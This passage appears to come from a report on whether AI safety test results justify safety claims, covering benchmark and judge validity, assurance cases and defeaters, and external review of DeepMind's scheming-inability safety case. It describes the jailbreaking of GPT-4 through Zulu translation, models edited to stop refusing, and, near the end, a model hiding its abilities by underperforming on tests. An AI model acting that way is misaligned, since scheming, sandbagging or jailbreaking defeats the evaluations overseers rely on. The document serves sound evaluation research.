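Only four categories met the condition: the first two in the table, plus adult content and economic harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that validity holds for concrete harms, which is too strong because three of the four margins were below 0.01 and malware, a very concrete harm, narrowly failed. The figures do support a narrower conclusion, that benchmarks rank models in much the same order on most concrete harms but rank them very differently on privacy, hate and political campaigning.

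The high figures in the second column mean that a model's rank on fraud nearly predicts its rank on malware, which seems to conflict with the HarmBench audit. The choice of models may explain some of this. Three of the 13 were *abliterated*, meaning edited to stop them refusing. These models probably rank as unsafe in almost every category, which would raise all the correlations.

### What the judge counts as harmful

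Khan and Hadfield-Menell also separated each benchmark's prompts from its *scorer*, the combination of judge model, instructions and threshold that turns an answer into a verdict. They collected one answer from each model to each prompt, then gave those answers to all five scorers. The table shows the verdicts on answers to prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks.

| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of answers judged unsafe |
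|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question to some extent | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks the policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

If a control's pass mark were "at most 20 per cent unsafe", the same answers from these models, taken together, would pass under one scorer and fail under the other four.

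Across all the prompts, changing the scorer typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9). This was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The safety rankings varied less at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe, while one model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions.

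The right threshold for calling a response unsafe depends on the control. An explanation of how data breaches happen might count as unsafe under a broad ethical rule but safe under a rule that looks for usable instructions. For a control against malware, working code matters more than an uneasy tone. The engineer should choose the threshold before seeing any results, since it's easy to prefer the one the agent passes.

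A judge can also apply the right rule badly. Suppose it flags a share s of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. The rate of flagged answers is then s times the rate of harmful ones. If a test of 520 prompts produces no flagged answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of flagged answers is 0.57 per cent, so the bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57/s per cent. That is 0.96 per cent if the judge catches 60 per cent of harmful answers, and there is no bound if it catches none.

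The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Such a sample may contain very few harmful answers, which makes overall agreement a poor measure of how well the judge detects harm. If 3 per cent of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer harmless agrees with a perfect human grader 97 per cent of the time. To estimate s, the tester needs extra answers that people have already judged harmful.

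The check can also go out of date. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that newer models write longer explanations, give partial help or refuse while still discussing the subject. A judge validated on short refusals may score such answers wrongly. They cite earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. They recommend validating judges on current models' answers, category by category, and reporting the judge's version and full instructions with every score.

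### From the test's inputs to real inputs

Even a perfect judge sees only the inputs that the tester chose. Let T(x) be the share of test inputs that are of kind x, U(x) the share in real use, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on that kind. The two failure rates are

test: Σ T(x) f(x), and use: Σ U(x) f(x).

Nothing in the first sum limits the second unless T and U are connected somehow. One possible *linking assumption* is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, so U(x) ≤ c × T(x) for every x. Then

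failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test.

With c = 10, the bound of 0.57 per cent from 520 prompts with no failures becomes 5.7 per cent. If real users send a kind of input that the test leaves out, no value of c is large enough, and the system could fail on every such input.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests from Kaur's calculations. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 53 per cent when they were translated into Zulu. An attacker who could try each request in several low-resource languages succeeded with 79 per cent of them. The English result was accurate, but it didn't show how GPT-4 would respond in Zulu, because the linking assumption (that the model recognises a harmful request equally well in any language) was false.

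For accidental harm, data about real use can help connect what a test measures to what the control is about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on the share of passes or failures. They suggest multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those for hateful or toxic content. In a public collection of conversations, 0.05 per cent of requests were about self-harm and 0.14 per cent were for hateful or toxic content. The model would therefore comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful or toxic ones per 100,000 queries. The estimated exposure differs by a factor of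 about six between the two categories, although the failure rates differ by a factor of only about two.

The calculation still assumes that the test requests in each category are as easy to refuse as the real ones. It also fits deliberate misuse poorly, because an attacker looks for the kind of request that works rather than drawing at random from ordinary conversations. A rare weakness can therefore account for most of the harm. Yu and colleagues also want testers to consider severity, which matters here because one successful request for a weapon could do more harm than thousands of insults.

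### The system that people actually use

The inequality also needs f(x) to be the same in the test and in use, which is a claim about the system. A deployed AI agent consists of a model, its standing instructions, its tools, its memory, various settings and perhaps a filter that blocks some inputs or answers. A test of the model alone may make the product look less safe than it is if the product has a good filter. It may make the product look safer if the product also has a web browser through which attackers can send it instructions. (A model that recognises the test can behave differently even if every setting is the same.)

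Small differences in how a test is set up can change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from Stanford's wider HELM project for the three models and 14 benchmarks they had in common. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, where a program marked free-text answers by looking for an exact match. The gap is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which showed the models how to format their answers. These correlations are rough because they cover only three models, but the order of the models changed even though the questions were the same.

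Customising a model is a bigger change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions and answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from roughly 5 to roughly 30 per cent. A company that relied on the developer's published refusal score after such training would be relying on a test of a different system.

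The network's guide recommends that prompts, interaction style and task difficulty resemble real use as far as is practical. It makes an exception when the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, which may require prompts tuned to that model. A company should say whether it tested typical use or maximum capability. The highest score an agent can reach with expert help is relevant to how dangerous a misuser could make it, but would exaggerate how reliable it is for an ordinary customer.

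### When a pass expires

A passing test shows how one configuration behaved on one date. It remains evidence for a control as long as everything the inference depends on stays the same, and different tests depend on different things. Some common changes might affect the evidence from the company's two tests as follows.

| Change | Ten connection attempts from the sandbox | Refusal test with 400 requests |
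|---|---|---|
| New model | Still informative, since the firewall doesn't depend on the model | Expired |
| New standing instructions for the agent | Still informative | Expired, though a smaller repeat may be enough |
| New tool that fetches web pages from outside the sandbox | Still informative about the firewall, but no longer enough for the full ban | Expired for requests that use the tool |
| New firewall rules | Expired | Still informative |
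| New version of the judge | Unaffected | Score the saved answers again before comparing results |
| Somebody publishes a new kind of attack | Unaffected, unless the attack uses the network | Still accurate for the 400 requests, but weaker support for "protected against misuse" |

If the company had instead watched whether the agent itself tried to escape, a new model would have made that result expire too.

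An old pass may not hold for a new model, even if the new model is better. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. A more accurate model could therefore be less consistent from run to run than its predecessor, or handle rephrased requests worse.

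A company that uses a model over the internet may not notice when the model changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4. They first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in three months. But every number in the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so neither had much ability to tell them apart. With equal numbers of primes and non-primes, the revised figures were 84 and 51 per cent. The model's behaviour had changed, so old results no longer applied, but the first test was misleading about what had changed.

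Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. The engineer can instead record what each test depends on, including the exact model version, and repeat only the tests whose dependencies have changed. A few tests should still run on a schedule, because somebody may forget to record a change or not know about it.

### What a narrow claim can support

A developer might object that no test would survive all this criticism. Every measure is imperfect, and refusing to use refusal scores would leave assessors with less evidence than before. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which ties validity to the particular claim that somebody wants to make. A broader claim needs more evidence. The engineer's result could support any of these claims, with increasing difficulty:

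1. The agent refused 396 of these 400 requests, according to this judge.
2. It refuses nearly all direct English requests for harmful programs.
3. It resists attempts to obtain malware by any method.
4. It is protected against misuse.

The first claim needs little more than an accurate record and a check of the judge. The second needs a representative sample of direct requests, and the third needs tests of the other methods. The fourth needs tests of other harms and a decision about how much misuse is tolerable. Stewart and colleagues accept this kind of defence. Their results are evidence against treating the HarmBench score as a measure of one tendency, but claims about particular behaviours in HarmBench can still hold.

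The defence is sound as long as the claim stays narrow. The tag names the fourth claim, so an engineer who defends the test by claiming only the second concedes that it doesn't show that the control holds. The pass can still be useful as one piece of evidence among several. Failures are often easier to interpret. If the agent writes working malware for a stranger, the company has found a breach of its protection, even if nobody can say what the overall score measures.

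### What NIST asks evaluators to state

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on how to report such claims. According to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first public draft of *NIST AI 800-2* appeared in January 2026, and comments closed on 31 March. In early December, the news page of the NIST centre that wrote the draft listed no final version. The guidance covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every evaluation objective.

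As the Princeton comment describes it, the draft recommends that evaluators define their objectives, choose benchmarks that meet them, document the test settings and track results over time. They should quantify the uncertainty and recognise that the statistics may not account for variation in the prompt format or the environment. They should also qualify their claims and consider reporting results for each item as well as averages. The draft lists publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers would add that nobody should present a single run as proof of a reliable ability, and that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

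The international network's guide builds on the draft and is more specific about validity. It recommends that evaluators define the construct in advance and state what the test leaves out. Its wording on both points closely follows Bean and colleagues' checklist. It also recommends documenting whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is merely related to it, or predicts a later outcome. For the company's 400 requests, an accurate entry would be that they directly measure refusal of blunt requests, and that such refusal is related to protection against misuse.

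But the guide excludes refusal testing from its scope, along with most questions about agents and the interpretation of results. The company can use the guide's advice on documenting the test. It would still have to decide for itself whether the refusal score, together with its other evidence, is enough to mark the misuse control as satisfied.

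## How assurance cases judge whether a test result is enough

A company can decide privately whether a test result is enough, or it can write down its reasons as an assurance case so that other people can check them. Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram, with the claim they want to establish at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

### The sandbox case in two notations

For the ban on outbound connections, a small case might look like this:

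- Claim 1: No program in the sandbox can make an outbound network connection.
  - Argument: Take each network route out of the sandbox in turn and show that the sandbox blocks it.
    - Claim 2: The sandbox blocks web connections.
      - Evidence: the log of ten refused connections
    - Claim 3: The sandbox blocks name lookups.
      - Evidence: none yet
    - Claim 4: The sandbox has no other network route out.
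      - Evidence: the design documents

The labels come from the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation. The other main notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), calls a claim a *goal*, an argument a *strategy* and an item of evidence a *solution*.

Tim Kelly and colleagues developed GSN at the University of York. The Software Engineering Institute report *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) explains its main symbols. A parallelogram contains the strategy, a rounded rectangle gives context (such as which version of the sandbox the case covers), and an oval marked "A" contains an assumption. A small diamond under a goal means that the goal still needs to be developed. The engineer would put one under Claim 3. The company's dashboard has no such symbol, so its tick for 03.13.06 doesn't show that Claim 3 is undeveloped.

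The diagram also separates two kinds of step, and a reviewer can accept one step and reject another. At the bottom, evidence has to support a claim, as the log is meant to support Claim 2. Higher up, claims have to support another claim. Claims 2, 3 and 4 together establish Claim 1, but Claims 2 and 3 alone would not, because the sandbox might have a third route.

### Three questions about an item of evidence

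Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, propose three questions for the bottom steps:

1. Can this type of evidence support the claim?
2. Can this particular item of that type support it?
3. Can we trust the item to do what we expect of it?

Assurance cases use four types of evidence: testing, repeatable analysis, review by people, and experience from use. Each has inherent limits. Testing covers only the cases somebody tried, so it is suitable but incomplete evidence for Claim 2. It is the wrong type for Claim 4, because a script can't try a route that its author doesn't know about. That claim needs an analysis or a review of the design.

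Hawkins and Kelly answer the second question by looking at relevance, assumptions, coverage and depth. The ten refused connections are relevant only if the script ran in the right version of the sandbox. Counting them as evidence assumes that the outside server was running. Their coverage is poor because they all went to one server. The depth of the test has to match the claim, so a test from inside the sandbox could not support a detailed claim about the structure of the firewall's code.

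The third question is how people produced the evidence. Hawkins and Kelly list what went into it and ask how each input could have gone wrong, using prompts such as "less" and "as well as". For people, "less" could mean that the tester lacked the necessary skill, and "as well as" could mean that the person who built the firewall also tested it. For tools, "less" could mean that the script is unreliable and reports errors that never happened. The test case may also define the wrong result as correct, as the sandbox test does when it counts every error as a blocked connection.

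Any weakness these questions expose is called an *assurance deficit*. The engineer can reduce it with *primary evidence*, which bears directly on the claim, or *backing evidence*, which gives reasons to trust the existing evidence. Reading the firewall's settings gives primary evidence for Claim 2. A positive control, such as running the script successfully on an unblocked machine, gives backing evidence. If neither is available, the engineer can narrow the claim but must then check whether the claims above it still follow.

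This procedure ends with a written justification of why the evidence is sufficient. It doesn't set a threshold, so two careful engineers could answer all three questions the same way and still disagree about whether ten attempts are enough.

### From what somebody measured to what is useful

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have a stricter method for deciding when to stop. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out its principles, and their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) explains how to assess a case that follows them.

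An assurance case can use evidence in two steps. The first leads to a claim about "something measured", which stays close to the observation, and the second leads to a claim about "something useful", which the rest of the case needs.

Their example of why this matters comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. But the measured claim is only about planes that came back, and planes with heavy engine damage mostly had not. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where the returning planes had few holes.

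In the sandbox test, the measured claim is that ten attempts by the script to reach one web server ended in errors. The useful claim is Claim 2, that the sandbox blocks web connections. Getting from one to the other requires *side claims*, extra conditions that make the step valid. For this test they would include:

- The server was running and reachable from outside the sandbox.
- The script tried to connect and did not fail for some other reason.
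- The errors mean that no packets got out.
- The firewall treats all other web servers in the same way as this one.
- The sandbox that the agent uses has the same rules as the tested copy.

If M is the measured claim, W the side claims taken together and U the useful claim, the step has the form

(W and M) implies U.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be *deductive* where possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. Many assurance cases contain *inductive* steps, in which the lower claims only suggest the upper one. An inductive step always contains an unstated doubt. Making the step deductive turns that doubt into a side claim that engineers can investigate, though the doubt itself remains. While building a case, an engineer can write "something missing here" as a side claim with no evidence, which keeps the gap visible.

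The same applies higher up in the case, where the argument takes each route in turn. That argument is deductive only because it includes Claim 4, that there are no other routes. Without Claim 4, the case could look complete and still be wrong.

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. "The server was switched off" is a defeater for the step from the ten errors to Claim 2. The engineer can show that it is false, change the case or the sandbox to deal with it, or accept it as a *residual doubt*. A case is finished when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that people have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

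This standard is demanding but doesn't require certainty. An unknown flaw in the processor might let data out of the sandbox. The company could record this doubt, judge its likelihood and consequences, and decide to accept it. It would have to investigate name lookups before accepting a similar doubt about them, because an open route for name lookups would make Claim 1 false and an agent could easily use it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement" that records how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they decided.

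The standard depends on who is looking for doubts. A team with little experience of network attacks may, in good faith, find no credible doubt about a leaky sandbox. The method, like conservative Bayesian inference, suits the firewall better than the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI systems lack the structure that could give reasons to believe they are safe.

### The weight of a pass

At the lowest level of an assurance case, an assessor must decide whether the evidence supports the useful claim strongly enough to accept it. One approach is to accept the claim C when its probability given the evidence E, P(C | E), is high. But this probability may be high only because the assessor already believed the claim. Assessors can use *confirmation measures* to assess how much the evidence itself contributed.

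Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including one from the economist John Maynard Keynes and one from the statistician I. J. Good:

Keynes = log( P(C | E) / P(C) )

Good = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

Keynes's measure compares the probability of the claim before and after the evidence. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the *bit*, and one bit on Good's measure means the evidence doubles the odds of the claim.

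Suppose the assessor thinks Claim 2 is as likely to be true as false. The test passes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true, because the script occasionally crashes. It passes with probability 0.6 if the claim is false, because the outside server is often down. After a pass, the probability of the claim is

P(C | E) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

Keynes's measure is log₂(0.61 / 0.5) ≈ 0.29 bits, and Good's is log₂(0.95 / 0.6) ≈ 0.66 bits. Both are low, so the pass is evidence for the claim but too weak to rely on.

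Suppose a second assessor starts out 95 per cent sure of the claim. The same pass raises the probability to about 97 per cent, which would satisfy a rule that accepts anything above 95. Good's measure is still 0.66 bits, but Keynes's falls to 0.03. Nearly all of the 97 per cent comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

A team can also use these measures to decide where to put effort. In Rushby's invented example, an incorrect system passes about 33 per cent of the time, partly because the *test oracle* is unreliable. The oracle is the means of deciding whether an outcome is correct, and it comes from the system's specification. If the team tests only after an assessment gives high confidence that the specification is testable, an incorrect system passes 13 per cent of the time. The weight of a pass on Good's measure then rises from 1.6 to 2.9 bits, although the tests are the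 same.

A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first. Getting the same result from the script a minute later adds little, because a server that was down for the first run would still be down. Suppose a colleague reviews the firewall's rules. Whatever the script reported, the colleague would find them in order with probability 0.95 if Claim 2 is true and 0.1 if it is false. Finding them in order would add 3.2 bits on Good's measure and raise the first assessor's confidence in the claim from 61 to 94 per cent.

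Few engineers could defend these probabilities to two decimal places. Bloomfield and Rushby don't require evidence to reach a fixed score, and they accept judgements such as "high" or "low" as long as the assessor considers how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One of their examples needs no calculation. A team has checked its test oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and some requirements have changed since. The check would have gone equally well whether or not the oracle judges the changed requirements correctly, so it isn't evidence that the oracle judges them correctly.

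### Confidence as doubts removed

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim using Francis Bacon's idea that people become more confident in a hypothesis by eliminating reasons to doubt it. They do not estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Engineers now call this way of building assurance cases *eliminative argumentation*. The reasons for doubt are called defeaters, and there are three kinds to look for.

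| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Traffic records show a program in the sandbox downloading a file |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The outside server was switched off, so any attempt would have failed |
| Undermining | The evidence | The log comes from a different sandbox |

If the traffic records are right, Claim 2 is false. If the server was off, the claim may still be true, but the ten errors are no longer evidence for it.

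If the team has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, the *Baconian probability* of the claim is i/n. In the report's worked example, a program has four blocks of code, and one successful test runs three of them. The claim is that no block contains an error so severe that the block fails every time it runs. There are eight defeaters:

- Each of the four blocks might contain such an error. The test eliminates three of these.
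- The reasoning from successful runs to the claim might be invalid. A short proof eliminates this.
- The tester might have judged the outcome wrongly, tested the wrong version or misidentified the blocks that ran. Nobody has checked any of these.

The Baconian probability is therefore 4/8. Goodenough and colleagues don't reduce this to 1/2, because 4/8 shows how many doubts the team found and how many remain.

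One argument is that counting the doubts a test removes explains its value better than ordinary probability does. In a program with four blocks of code, a test might run every block except the third. If one block in a thousand contains an error that running it would reveal, the program has a 99.6 per cent chance of being free of such errors before the test and a 99.9 per cent chance after passing it, so the test seems hardly worth running. Counted in doubts about the blocks, confidence goes from 0/4 to 3/4, and the engineer can see that the third block still has to be run.

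The fraction has serious limits as a score. The same program has only two paths from start to finish, and the test follows one of them. An engineer who organised the case by paths would therefore score the test 1/2 instead of the 3/4 it got by blocks, so scores from different cases can't be compared. All defeaters count equally, however likely or harmful they are. Once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt about a failure rate, another 15,000 don't raise the score.

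Doubts that nobody has listed don't count towards the score. A team that thinks of two defeaters and eliminates both scores 2/2, while a team that thinks of ten and eliminates eight scores only 8/10, even though it probably knows much more about its system. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list will ever be complete, and compare it to a list of hazards, which engineers also have to use knowing that it may grow. That is a good reason to make the list, but not to treat a full score as a sign that the claim is true.

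Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a team can also raise its count of resolved defeaters by listing and resolving ones that differ only trivially. They would judge a search for defeaters the way engineers judge a search for hazards, by the record of the method and how diligently people applied it.

### Calculating confidence in a whole case

A full assurance case may contain thousands of claims and items of evidence, so a single figure for belief in the top claim is attractive. Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate one. The usual idea is to treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold chosen in advance (Nešić et al., 2021).

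In a 2016 NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another. Six used the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence or related methods, which distinguish disbelief from uncertainty. One used weighted averages. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce its inventors' example, then changed the example to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit this kind of change.

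In one example, the claim is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its hazards. The technique's inventors were 85 per cent confident that the list of hazards was complete, and the technique gave 89 per cent confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. Raising it to 99.9 per cent gave 90 per cent confidence in safety, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent still gave 86 per cent. The technique would therefore give nearly the same confidence in safety even if an engineer was almost certain that the list had gaps.

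Another technique's rating depended on how people divided up the hazards. The system had 21 hazards, and although the evidence for one of them was very bad, the technique rated the support for the safety claim at 0.765 out of 1, which counted as acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then combined 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anybody knew about it, and the rating fell to 0.079. The good evidence for many small hazards had hidden the bad evidence for one.

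A third technique included a questionnaire for judging whether a list of hazards was trustworthy. Its questions covered whether the checker was independent of the author, whether records showed who had attended the workshops, and whether there was information about the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn top marks on all three, because the last question covered only whether the information existed, not whether it showed that they were competent.

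The inventors had little evidence that their techniques worked. In the best experiment, 31 master's students assessed parts of arguments, and the technique's results differed from the students' assessments by roughly one step on a five-step scale. The students differed from their own earlier answers by nearly as much. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the technique's parameters. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but their opinion doesn't show that it does.

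Graydon and Holloway argue that only studies of typical analysts and typical cases could show that these examples are unusual and that the techniques are accurate on average. Nobody had done such studies. They also reject the argument that an imperfect number is better than none, because readers may trust a number more than a written judgement with equally weak support.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that many of the techniques are unreliable, but think the problem is that people use them to judge two things at once, whether the argument is logically sound and how confident to be in it. They would settle the logic first and calculate a probability only for sound cases. This would deal with both of the numerical examples above. An assessor who distrusted the list of hazards would reject the side claim that it is complete, and the case would fail before anyone calculated a probability. Very bad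 evidence for one hazard would also make the case unsound, however people grouped the other twenty. However, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet run their own tools on Graydon and Holloway's examples, and a person would still have to decide when a side claim is good enough to accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations also show why a final percentage can mislead. Suppose each claim in a case rests on three lower claims and a side claim, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure of every item at the bottom. Multiplying the probabilities gives 96 per cent one level up, then 85, 52 and 7 per cent at the next three levels, so a large, careful case would seem worse than a small one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such figures too pessimistic to take literally, but use them to compare parts of a case and find weak ones.

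The same arithmetic applies to AI developers' safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and suggests that very high confidence in the lowest claims would be hard to reach, especially where they involve judgements about the future. This is partly because every claim in that argument had to hold. An argument with several independent lines of support might support higher confidence.

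Using numbers to compare parts of a case is more modest, and easier to defend, than using them to decide whether to release a system. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe how engineers can vary the confidence in each item and see which change most affects the top claim. They also point out that a tree diagram doesn't show when one factor undermines several branches. For example, if the company's network map is wrong, the script may have tested the wrong route, and the analyst who used the map for Claim 4 may have missed another route.

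### How favourable evidence can lower confidence

Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate lines of argument, or "legs", such as testing and mathematical proof. They hope that if one leg has a flaw, the other will still hold. Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian belief network in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) to examine how much confidence a second leg adds. They found that it can add a great deal, but that a second leg which supports the claim can also leave people less confident than the first leg alone. Goodenough and colleagues explain that this can happen when the second leg casts doubt on something the first one relied on.

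An invented example with the company's refusal test shows how. An acceptable agent gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 100, and an unacceptable one to 1 in 10. The assessor thinks the two equally likely. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the grader is broken and passes every answer. After n passes and no failures, the probability that the agent is acceptable is

(0.95 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.10).

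The probability that the agent is acceptable is 89 per cent after 30 passes but only 53 per cent after 500, little better than before the test. Even an acceptable agent would be expected to give about five harmful answers to 500 requests, so a working grader would be very unlikely to pass them all. The best explanation for a perfect record is therefore a broken grader, whose results provide no information about the agent.

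The last 470 passes would have been slightly favourable on their own. They lower confidence only because they discredit the grader that also produced the first 30. A calculation that treats each pass as a separate point in the agent's favour cannot show this, so an assessor has to ask what the pieces of evidence have in common. If the grader also fails some answers that people have already judged harmful, the 500 passes become very strong evidence.

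### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors", missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

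According to Graydon and Holloway, a British government committee concluded in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Safety cases were supposed to prevent this by making companies identify their own risks and explain how they controlled them. The Nimrod safety case shows that people can also write an explanation without thinking, particularly if they believe they already know the answer.

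The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised the approach in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). One of her main objections is that it encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and explain away evidence against it. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a strong reason to do both. If nine of the script's ten attempts fail and one succeeds, the engineer may blame the success on a glitch and run the script again, but is unlikely to look for a glitch if all ten fail.

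Supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it credible, although they reject some other criticisms because those rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

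One proposed answer is a *counter-case*, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The company could ask a second engineer to argue that a program in the sandbox *can* make an outbound connection. That engineer would succeed by finding the open route for name lookups, which the first engineer had no reason to look for. As with penetration testing, a failed attempt is stronger evidence that the control holds if the second engineer had more skill, time and access.

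Independent reviewers are another defence, since they don't need the system to pass. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then a company may have promised a release date, and changing the design is expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to look for defeaters at every step. They also warn that too much fear of missing something can lead to a case full of unnecessary evidence, or to the rejection of a good system.

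Recording defeaters, including false alarms, lets a reviewer see which doubts the developers considered and how they answered them. These records are often poor. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and lists 16 things a record should contain, including who raised the doubt and their expertise, which version of the system it concerned, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains, and what should prompt another review. For the dead server, the company might record that the engineer checked the server from another machine just before the test, and that someone must repeat the check with every run.

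A form with 16 requirements could also become a formality. Gohar and colleagues have tried their form on two example systems but have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers find mistakes. They hope better records will make it harder to game an audit, but a team that wants to look thorough could still fill in cards for easy doubts and leave out the hard ones.

None of these methods works if the people using them don't want to find problems. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss Boeing's 737 Max, which crashed twice because of design faults in its flight control software. They argue that the crashes don't refute the methods, because Boeing had not followed established safety requirements and the regulator's oversight was weak. They conclude that the methods can't operate effectively outside a genuine safety culture.

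## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases

Some AI developers now publish safety cases for their models, or risk reports that serve a similar purpose, and outside reviewers have examined several of them. Much of the evidence about a language model comes from tests, and the reviewers focused on what those tests could show.

### DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

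An AI model is *scheming* if it covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were.

Phuong and colleagues argued that a scheming model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, which is enough knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan with, to cause severe harm. They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no worrying level of either ability. They claimed that a model that doesn't succeed on these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use.

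Their conclusion follows if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, so a mistake about one of them need not matter. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has each ability despite the test results. If these doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 1 per cent. But they may not be independent, because a model that underperforms on purpose could do so on all sixteen tests. If half of each 10 per cent comes from the possibility that the model has both abilities and hid them, the chance that it has both is at least 5 per cent.

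In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case using Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the main claim before the project began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

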